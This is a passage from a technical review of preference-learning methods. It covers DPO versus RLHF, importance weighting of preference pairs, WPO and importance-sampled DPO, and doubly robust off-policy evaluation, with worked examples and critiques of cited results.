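The last two premises describe the pool. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) combine them informally in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, where they say that DPO needs an infinite dataset covering all prompts and responses to reach the optimal policy. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), whether the estimated rewards all converge to the true ones also depends critically on which items the data compare. For language models, the third premise holds mostly in theory, since a real pool contains almost none of the possible responses.

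The shortage of data also affects pairs that are in the pool, because most of them have only one verdict. This turns out to be central to a recent dispute over whether DPO really does the same thing as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that it does so only under a condition on the reference policy. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$ measure how strongly a policy favors the chosen response. The RLHF optimum satisfies

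$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favors the rejected response strongly enough, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative, and the RLHF policy still prefers the response that judges like less. Yang and colleagues say that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if this never happens in the dataset. Otherwise, DPO keeps increasing $\delta_\pi$ while RLHF stops at a negative value.

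For example, the reference might assign log-probabilities of −42 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one, so that $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = -4$. If judges prefer the chosen response 55% of the time, the reward difference is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF raises $\delta$ by 2, to −2, which leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely as the chosen one. If the pool holds many verdicts on this pair and 55% of them favor the chosen response, the DPO loss is also lowest at $\delta = -2$, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails. If the pool holds only one verdict, the DPO loss keeps falling as $\delta$ rises past −2.

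The invariance argument therefore does not need this condition as a fifth premise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. The divergence they describe arises when DPO treats each recorded verdict as certain, which the fourth premise rules out. In practice, similar pairs with opposite verdicts can restrain the model because it cannot fit each one separately, but how well this works depends on which pairs the pool contains.

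They also measured how often the condition fails. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, with $\beta = 0.1$, it failed for 45.5% of pairs. However, the scores behind this figure were probably not on the scale that the formula requires. The formula's reward term averaged only 0.20, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference that small would split judges almost evenly, at 50.5% to 49.5%. With rewards so small, the 45.5% mostly counts pairs in which the reference gave the rejected response a higher probability.

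In another test, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They used the rest for preference training. DPO reached length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, which adds a margin to push the chosen response ahead of the rejected one, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A bad reference clearly hurts DPO. But the margin works by moving the model further from the reference than the RLHF objective would allow, so the higher win rates are not evidence that DPO missed the RLHF optimum.

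## Reweighting preference pairs by inverse propensity

Reweighting is unnecessary when the premises of the invariance argument hold. But if the policy class cannot express the true reward, the mix of pairs in a pool affects what DPO learns, and reweighting can change that mix without new labels.

### The weight for a pair

Suppose a developer draws both responses independently from the logging policy $\mu$, and the judge's choice depends only on the prompt and the two responses. The pool then contains a given record with a probability proportional to

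$$P(x)\,\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)\,p^*(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

If the responses came from another distribution $q$, only the two middle factors would change. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the importance weight:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{q(y_w\mid x)\,q(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) derive the weight in this form in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probabilities of the prompt and the judge's preference cancel. Multiplying each pair's loss by $w$ makes the expected average over the pool equal the expected loss over pairs from $q$, for the same reason that dividing clicks by propensities works. The preference probability does not cancel if the developer used scores or verdicts to decide which pairs to keep, as with best-against-worst pairs or a margin filter.

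Raja and Vats (2025) use a closely related weight in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*. They train on pairs, each with one item the user clicked and one other item, using a logistic loss much like DPO's. They weight only the clicked item, by the target policy's probability of recommending it divided by the old system's probability of showing it. In a response pool, the logging policy generated both responses, so the weight needs a ratio for each.

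### Choosing the target distribution

Someone has to choose $q$, and the choice determines where the model will be most accurate. There are three obvious candidates.

A uniform $q$ gives the weight $1/(\mu(y_w)\mu(y_l))$, the direct counterpart of inverse propensity scoring for clicks. This choice makes sense for a short list of candidates. For a language model, a uniform distribution over all token strings would put almost all its probability on gibberish, and the largest weights would go to the most unusual responses in the pool.

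With $q = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the loss averages over pairs that the model would have generated before preference training. The developer computes the inverse propensity weights once, and they all equal 1 if the reference policy generated the pool.

With $q = \pi_\theta$, the loss averages over pairs the current model would write, which is what online DPO trains on. These weights change at every step, but training has to treat them as constants when computing the gradient. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss on a finite pool by making both responses improbable. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same ratio to single responses in supervised fine-tuning.

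The three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and a one-parameter policy, shows how much the choice of $q$ can matter. In its harmful pool, 80% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, which happens when the logging policy generates each of those two responses eight times as often as response 2. The table gives the DPO optimum for $\beta = 1$ under different weights. The first two choices of $q$ are the same here because the reference policy is uniform.

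| Target distribution | Weighted share of comparisons: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pool) | 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.44, 0.24, 0.32 | 1.91 |
| Uniform or reference | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Current policy | 26%, 11%, 63% | 0.11, 0.63, 0.26 | 2.36 |

The average reward before training was 2.00, and RLHF with the true rewards would reach about 2.42 with the same one-parameter policy. Weighting therefore recovers most of the reward lost to selection bias in this example. Weighting by the current policy does best because it puts more weight on comparisons involving responses the model gives more often as it trains. But the example has only three responses, and their propensities are known exactly.

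### Why raw weights fail on long texts

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio $q(y)/\mu(y)$ is the product of the per-token ratios. If the current policy gives every token a probability 5% higher than the logging policy did, the ratio is about 130 after 100 tokens and $4\times10^{10}$ after 500. If every probability is 5% lower, the ratio is 0.006 after 100 tokens and $7\times10^{-12}$ after 500. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the product can become extremely large or small even when every token's ratio stays within narrow limits.

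In real text some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. What remains can still ruin an estimate. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of pairs when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single pair dominates. Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation $s$, and that both responses have $T$ tokens. If the sum of the logarithms is roughly normal, the effective sample size is a share $e^{-2Ts^2}$ of the pool:

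| Standard deviation per token | Responses of 100 tokens | Responses of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.0045% |

In the last case, a pool of 60,000 pairs would be worth fewer than three. A standard deviation of 0.1 means that the two policies typically differ by about 10% on a token's probability, a modest difference between two language models.

### Taming the weights, and the bias this adds

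Every common remedy makes the weights more equal or rescales them. The table applies several of these remedies to an invented batch of five pairs in which each response is 100 tokens long.

| Method | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 20, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.37 |
| Self-normalized | 4.24, 0.42, 0.21, 0.11, 0.02 | 1.37 |
| Clipped at 5 | 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.44 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 6.90, 1.82, 1, 0.53, 0.11 | 2.05 |
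| Flattened, exponent 0.5 | 4.47, 1.41, 1, 0.71, 0.32 | 2.65 |
| Length-normalized | 1.030, 1.007, 1, 0.993, 0.977 | 5.00 |
| Flattened, exponent 0.001 | 1.003, 1.001, 1, 0.999, 0.998 | 5.00 |

A high effective sample size is not a goal in itself. Ignoring the weights altogether would also give 5.

Self-normalization divides each weight by the average weight. Raja and Vats found that this made estimates of a policy's value less variable in simulated click logs. It also introduces a bias that shrinks as the number of observations grows, but small training batches contain few observations. In a batch of one pair, the self-normalized weight is always 1, so nothing is corrected. Self-normalization also leaves the ratios between weights unchanged, so the first pair still dominates the batch above.

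Clipping underweights the pairs above the cap. The target distribution produces these pairs far more often than the logging policy did, so the bias is largest where the two differ most.

Flattening raises the weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). The developer then effectively trains on pairs from a distribution proportional to $\mu^{1-\eta}q^{\eta}$, which lies between the pool and the target.

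Relative weights replace the logging probability in the denominator with a mixture:

$$\frac{q}{\alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)q}.$$

This ratio, with $q$ and $\mu$ now standing for the probability of the whole pair, cannot exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 10 when $\alpha = 0.9$. It again undercorrects for pairs the target strongly favors. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of ratio in a new training loss, comparing chosen responses with a mixture of chosen and rejected ones. They explain that ordinary gradient clipping is no substitute because it shrinks the batch's gradient only after the pairs have been added up, when a few extreme pairs may already have set its direction.

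Length normalization takes the $T$-th root of the ratio for a response of $T$ tokens, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a reinforcement learning method, made this popular. According to *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), without normalization a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. But the root differs from the quantity in the derivation. It gives the same weight, 1.05, to a 500-token response that the current policy favors by a factor of $4\times10^{10}$ and a five-token response that it favors by a factor of 1.28.

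Another option comes from reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that token and proves that this gives an unbiased gradient when the training signal is a sum over tokens. The DPO loss is not a sum over tokens, because it applies a logistic function to the total for both responses.

### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

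Ackermann and colleagues apply the pair weight to the reward model in RLHF. This model normally learns only from pairs of the SFT model's responses, but it has to score responses from a policy that keeps moving further from the SFT model.

They argue that this procedure can fail even with unlimited data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model that best fits pairs from the SFT model, and $\theta^*$ the one that best fits pairs from the current policy. More comparisons from the SFT model bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$. If $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ differ, the estimate is therefore inconsistent for $\theta^*$, and the policy trained on it generally isn't the best one.

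Ackermann and colleagues note that the problem is covariate shift under misspecification. They assume that no reward model in the class matches the judges exactly.

The weighted estimate converges to $\theta^*$, but the bound on its error is proportional to the largest weight, $W$. One of the bound's two terms shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of pairs, so if $W$ rose from 1 to 130, keeping that term constant would take about 17,000 times as many pairs.

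Ideally, one would retrain the reward model after every update of the policy. The practical version does so a few times:

1. Sample pairs from the SFT model, have them labeled, and train a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Compute each original pair's weight, with the current policy as $q$ and the SFT model as $\mu$, and retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs.
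4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's optimizer and its value function (a network that predicts future reward), and return to step 2.

No step after the first needs new labels. On eight A100 chips, the three-stage version took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

In the experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaced human judges. It labeled 278,496 pairs, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred, and later compared the trained models' responses with reference responses. The table shows the win rates, which are averages over three runs for Pythia 1B on summarization and come from single runs for the rest.

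| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | Two-stage | Three-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
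| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

WPO, discussed below, is a weighted form of DPO. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the team replaced PPO with a related algorithm. The three-stage method beat PPO in all six settings, and again when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeler and judge (70.4% against 57.0%). With small preference datasets, DPO and WPO did better than the reinforcement learning methods.

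### How much of the gain do the weights earn?

All the language-model runs in the table used relative weights with $\alpha = 0.9$, raised to the power 0.001. The relative ratio cannot exceed 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is 1.0023, so no pair's weight could be more than 0.23% above the standard weight of 1. Even a pair that had become ten billion times less likely under the current policy would keep a weight of about 0.98. Ackermann and colleagues liken the exponent to taking a geometric mean over the 106 tokens of their longest chat responses, but a geometric mean would use an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times as large.

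Their ablation, with one run per row, points to a different source for much of the improvement:

| Method (Pythia 1B, summaries) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, KL reference moved to the current policy | 67.5% |
| Two-stage method | 68.6% |
| Three-stage method | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone, without retraining the reward model, gained 7.9 points. The two-stage method was only 1.1 points better than that, and the three-stage method was 4.2 points better. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped but did not match the full method.

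Even the remaining gap may come from retraining the reward model rather than from the weights. A retrained reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may lose that advantage. The ablation doesn't include a run that moves the reference and retrains the reward model on the same schedule but with every weight set to 1, which would separate the two effects.

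Varying the exponent gives little sign that stronger weights help. With two stages and no mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, while PPO reached 64.4%. If the correction were the main reason for the higher win rates, a thirtyfold increase in the exponent should have had a clearer effect.

A toy experiment supports the principle better. The "responses" were points in a plane, the reward model had only four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate on the current policy's points. Retraining it with weights restored much of that accuracy, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds, while standard PPO stagnated. Raw weights are manageable in this setting because each response is two numbers instead of a hundred tokens.

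### Weighted preference optimization

Weighted preference optimization leaves out the logging policy altogether. *WPO* (2024) tries to make data from other models resemble on-policy data by multiplying the DPO loss for each pair by

$$w(y_w)\,w(y_l), \qquad w(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A pair counts for more if the current model finds both responses likely. For example, if the model gives the tokens of two responses an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.5, the pair has a weight of 0.25. At an average of 0.25, the weight is 0.06.

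Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO's weight, in the version without length normalization, does not correct for how often each response appears in the pool. The pool contains each response in proportion to $\mu(y)$, so weighting by $\pi_\theta(y)$ produces an average over the product $\mu(y)\pi_\theta(y)$, whereas a proper correction would give $\pi_\theta(y)$ alone. The two agree, up to a constant, only if the logging policy is uniform. If the current policy assigns two pairs equal probability but the pool contains the first ten times as often as the second, WPO gives both the same weight, so the first has ten times the total influence when the two should have equal influence. *WPO* also proposes scaled versions of the weight, but according to Ackermann and colleagues they have the same flaw.

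They nevertheless call the weight a reasonable heuristic, and a uniform logging policy a defensible assumption when the real one is unknown. They also write that WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, but their results in the table above show WPO ahead in three of the six settings and behind in the other three.

This weighting might help despite the missing denominator. Pairs that are very unlikely under the current model train it to choose between answers it would hardly ever give, and a model with limited capacity may do better if it is trained mostly on the others. This applies especially to rejected responses, because lowering the probability of an already improbable response changes little in practice. In *WPO*, weighting only the rejected response accounts for most of the gain.

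Changing how much each pair influences training can also help for reasons unrelated to selection, so an improvement from a weighted loss isn't evidence that the weights removed a bias from the pool. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) study a family of losses that includes DPO. The losses all have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough, and differ only in how much influence each pair has during training. Some of them gave higher win rates and more varied responses than DPO.

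Speech synthesis offers a harder test, because the chosen responses can come from human speakers. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, paired real recordings, converted to the model's speech tokens, with the model's own output as the rejected response. They measured the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong on two test sets:

| Method | LibriTTS | SEED TTS Eval |
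|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 4.59% | 6.33% |
| WPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 4.81% | 6.58% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 29.78% | 63.02% |
| WPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 25.57% | 49.08% |

Neither method improved on the untrained model's error rate of 3.87% on LibriTTS. The weights reduced the damage when $\beta$ was very small but did slightly worse than plain DPO at the more usual setting. Both methods lowered the probability of the human recordings they were supposed to favor.

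### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, put a full ratio into the DPO loss. They assume that the reference policy wrote the pool, so the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The weight $w$ is meant to correct DPO's regularization. Near the start of training, the DPO loss behaves like the sum of two terms, one that rewards a larger gap $h$ between the chosen and rejected responses and one that penalizes $h^2$. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the second term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty in RLHF. This proportionality fails when the pairs come from an older policy, and the penalty weakens as the model moves away from that policy.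 Multiplying by $w$ restores the proportionality, provided that the two policies have the same support.

The weights need a cap to be usable. The text describes a maximum weight, but the printed formula takes the larger of the weight and a threshold, which would set a minimum. In tests on summaries, the best cap was a weight of about 2.7 (a natural logarithm of 1).

Nguyen and colleagues compared their weighted method with DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4 preferred their model's replies to the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, after training on UltraFeedback, their method had a win rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for a rival method with a stronger penalty. The difference was clearest in summarization with weak regularization. DPO and several variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and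 then got worse, while the weighted method stayed closer to the reference model and kept its quality.

These gains probably do not come from correcting selection. Other models wrote the responses in both datasets, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the wrong denominator for their weights. At the first training step $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every pair gets a weight of 1 regardless of which model wrote it. A real correction would start with weights based on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\mu$, which varies from pair to pair.

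The weight in fact measures how far the model has moved on each pair. During training, both chosen and rejected responses became less likely, so the average ratio fell, and pairs with small weights stopped affecting the model. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. That would explain why the method prevents deterioration late in training even on pools where its propensities are wrong.

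*SIPO* (2025) adapts the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. It computes a clipped weight for each step instead of one enormous product for the whole image.

### When nobody knows the propensities

Ackermann and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs the logging policy's probability for every training response. In their experiments, the SFT model generated all the pairs at a temperature of 1, so its probabilities were the propensities. At other temperatures, the sampling probabilities differ from the model's raw ones, and the developer needs a record of the temperature to compute them. Reinforcement learning systems often store the sampler's probabilities as they generate text, and *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes all its ratios from such records. Preference pools usually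 contain the text without these probabilities.

When a pool contains responses from several models, there is more than one choice of probability for the denominator. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compares two choices for logged data in general. Naive IPS divides by the probability under the model that produced the item. Balanced IPS divides by the average probability over all the models, weighted by how much data each supplied. Suppose two models each wrote half of a pool, and a response has probability 0.20 under the first, 0.01 under the second and 0.10 under the target policy. Naive IPS gives the response a weight of 0.5 if the first model wrote it and 10 if the second did. Balanced IPS avoids the large weight by giving it about 0.95 in both cases.

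Outsiders cannot calculate balanced weights for UltraFeedback because they have no way to compute the probability that GPT-4 or Bard assigns to a stored text. Even if they could, the weights would require the probability of each of the 255,864 responses under all 17 models, or about 4.3 million evaluations. The average would also have to run over pairs of models, because the four responses to a prompt come from four different models.

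A possible substitute is an open model fine-tuned to imitate the pool, but its errors multiply across tokens, just as the ratios do. If its token probabilities were all 1% too low, the weight of a 500-token response would be about 150 times too large. Text written by people, such as the annotators' own responses in HelpSteer2, has the same problem because there is no recorded probability of a person writing a given sentence, so any propensity has to come from a model of human writing.

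Another approach estimates the ratio directly. The developer samples unlabeled responses from the target policy and trains a classifier to distinguish them from pool responses. If there are equally many of each and the classifier gives a response an 80% chance of coming from the target policy, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, describes classification odds as the form weighting takes when the probabilities are unknown. The estimate is useful only when the two sources are hard to tell apart. If the classifier can recognize the target policy's style almost perfectly, nearly all its odds will be close to zero or very large, and the effective sample size will collapse again.

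Edited text has more than one author, which can make its propensity hard to compute. *InCo-DPO* (2025) combines on-policy and off-policy data instead of reweighting, and Vu and colleagues describe how it joins the opening of a stronger model's response to a continuation by the model in training. The probability of such a response is the stronger model's probability for the opening times the probability that the model in training gives the continuation. Right after sampling, the second factor appears in both the numerator and denominator of the importance weight and cancels, so only the opening needs a propensity. Text that a person has revised throughout can't be divided this way, and even a complete record of the first draft's probabilities would not give the propensity of the final version.

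## Judging a new model from an old pool

Importance weights are also useful after training. Suppose a developer has judges' labels for an old model's responses and wants to know how judges would rate a new model, without paying for new labels. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the old pool.

The methods are easiest to explain when judges give each response its own score between 0 and 1. Let $s(x,y)$ be the average score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The value of the new model, the target policy $\pi$, is its expected score:

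$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big].$$

The pool has $n$ records, each with a prompt $x_i$, a response $y_i$ from the logging policy $\mu$ and a score $s_i$.

### Four estimators and the proof of double robustness

The direct method fits a reward model $\hat s$ to the pool and averages its predictions over responses from the new model:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\hat s(x_i,y)\big].$$

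It needs no propensities, but the reward model's errors on the new responses go straight into the estimate. IPS uses only the recorded scores, and its self-normalized form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac1n\sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of recorded scores, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them, while the IPS estimate can fall outside that range.

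The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights only to correct the reward model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} + \frac1n\sum_i w_i\big(s_i-\hat s(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Let $\hat w$ be the weights that the developer actually uses and $w$ the correct ones, and assume that the developer fitted $\hat w$ and $\hat s$ on other data. The direct method falls short of the true value by $\mathbb{E}_\pi[s-\hat s]$ on average. This equals $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w(s-\hat s)]$ if the logging policy can produce every response that the target policy gives. The correction adds $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat w(s-\hat s)]$, which leaves an average error of

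$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}\big]-V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\big[(\hat w-w)(s-\hat s)\big].$$

The error is zero if either the weights or the reward model is right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the estimate is still accurate when either one is good but not exact.

In this example, one prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The old model gives A 80% of the time, and the new model gives B 80% of the time. Judges score A at 0.5 and B at 0.9 on average, so the new model's value is 0.82, while the average score in the pool is 0.58. The wrong reward model in the table predicts 0.7 for B, and the wrong propensities are 50% for each response.

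| Estimator | Wrong reward model, right propensities | Right reward model, wrong propensities | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| IPS | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Self-normalized | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

With the right propensities, each record of B has a weight of 4. B makes up 20% of the pool and the reward model scores it 0.2 too low, so the correction adds 0.2 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the direct method's estimate of 0.66. With the right reward model, the residuals average zero, so the correction also averages zero, even with the wrong weights.

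A wrong reward model can still reduce noise. If the pool has 1,000 yes-or-no scores and the propensities are right, the standard error is 0.047 for IPS, 0.020 for the doubly robust estimator with the wrong reward model, and 0.018 for self-normalization. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain that self-normalization helps because in large samples it behaves like a doubly robust estimator whose reward model predicts the same score, $V(\pi)$, for every response. They prove that another constant is usually better. In this example the best constant is 0.93, which lowers the standard error to 0.017.

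### Ranked responses as logged lists

Judges of language models compare responses more often than they score them. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, therefore treat a group of responses as an ordered list, like a page of search results. Each prompt has $L$ candidate responses. The logging policy draws $K$ of them one at a time without replacement, and a person reorders the list by preference. A policy's value is the probability that the first response in its own list is the person's favorite.

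For the direct method, they fit a Plackett–Luce model to the human rankings. Standard IPS weights each list by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. They improve on this by assuming that the person's ranking depends on which responses are in the list but not on their original order. The weights then apply to sets:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SetIPS}} = \frac1n\sum_i \frac{\nu_\pi(S_i)}{\nu_\mu(S_i)}\;\pi(y_i^*\mid S_i).$$

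Here $\nu(S)$ is the probability that a policy draws the set $S$ in any order, $y_i^*$ is the person's favorite, and $\pi(y_i^*\mid S_i)$ is the probability that the target policy lists that favorite first, given the set. Seven responses can be ordered in 5,040 ways but form only one set, so every weight is 1 when the list includes all seven candidates. A doubly robust version, SetDR, adds the fitted preference model.

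The printed formula for $\pi(y^*\mid S)$ divides the favorite's probability by the total probability of the set. This matches the sampling rule only when the list includes every candidate. If three candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the list contains the first two, the formula gives a 66.7% chance that the most likely one was drawn first, but the sampling rule gives 63.6%. SetIPS therefore has a small bias for shorter lists, despite the paper's proof that it is unbiased.

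In simulations with seven candidates and a correct preference model, SetDR had the smallest errors and the ordinary doubly robust estimator came second. When Bhargava and colleagues distorted the features behind the preferences, the direct method became worse than the IPS estimators, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected.

They also used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The logging policy was based on the probabilities that Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, gave to the seven responses, and the target policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses, and standard IPS was the least accurate at every length. For pairs, the direct method did well because most true values were close to 0.5, so a constant guess was hard to beat. Nectar is older than both models, so neither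 wrote the responses. Rescaling the probabilities over seven fixed texts also leaves out most of the difficulty of evaluating free text.

The definition of value is a more serious limitation, because it measures how well a model orders its own responses, not how good they are. A model that almost always gives one of two excellent responses, each equally often, has a value of about 0.5 for pairs, and so does a model that alternates between two terrible ones. When Bhargava and colleagues used their estimators as training objectives, some did well, but DPO was among the best methods in every test.

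### Doubly robust alignment

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate something closer to what a developer wants to know, which is how often judges would prefer the new model's response to one from the logging policy. Let $z$ be 1 if the judge preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat g(y,y')$ be a preference model's predicted probability that $y$ beats $y'$. Each record contributes

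$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\hat w(y_1)-\hat w(y_2)\big]\big[z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big].$$

The expectation uses the preference model to compare new responses with the two old ones. The rest of the formula corrects the preference model's errors. If the judge preferred $y_1$ more strongly than the preference model predicted, and the new model favors $y_1$ over $y_2$ more than the logging policy did, the correction raises the estimate.

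Only one side of each comparison has to represent the new model, so $\hat w$ is the ratio for a single response instead of the product of two ratios. For 100-token responses whose token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, using one ratio raises the effective sample size from 14% of the pool to 37%.

Either the preference model or the estimate of the logging policy may be wrong, as long as the other is right. The paper calls the logging policy the reference policy because it assumes that they are the same. If the propensities are correct, the preference model can be arbitrary as long as $\hat g(y,y')$ and $\hat g(y',y)$ add up to 1, a requirement that follows from the formula. A model that adds five percentage points for whichever response comes first would bias the estimate by 0.05. Averaging its predictions over both orders removes this bias.

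Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews. They had trained a model with DPO and calculated by simulation that its reviews beat those of the logging policy 68.1% of the time. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the propensities wrong by taking them from the base model before fine-tuning. The estimator's error became small as the sample grew if only one of the two was wrong, but it was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 pairs if both were.

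Their training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximizes the estimated preference minus a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy. Apart from terms for regularization and sampling, the bound for PPO grows with the error in the reward model, the bound for DPO with the error in the reference policy, and the bound for DRPO with the product of the two. If both errors were 0.1, the product would be 0.01. However, a larger upper bound does not show that DPO does worse. Under the premises of the invariance argument, DPO recovers the correct reward differences even if its reference policy did not generate the pool.

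GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, DRPO clearly beat both DPO and PPO. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly matched DPO, while a version with a more general preference model did best. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain on summaries to robustness, because the reference policy came from a different dataset, but they did not run a test that varied only the reference policy's quality. Unlike DPO, DRPO also samples new responses during training and scores them with the preference model, so the new samples could explain part of the gain.

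Double robustness protects the estimate but does not change the quantity being estimated. Like IPO, DRPO maximizes the average win rate against the logging policy, so the response it favors can still depend on which policy generated the pool.

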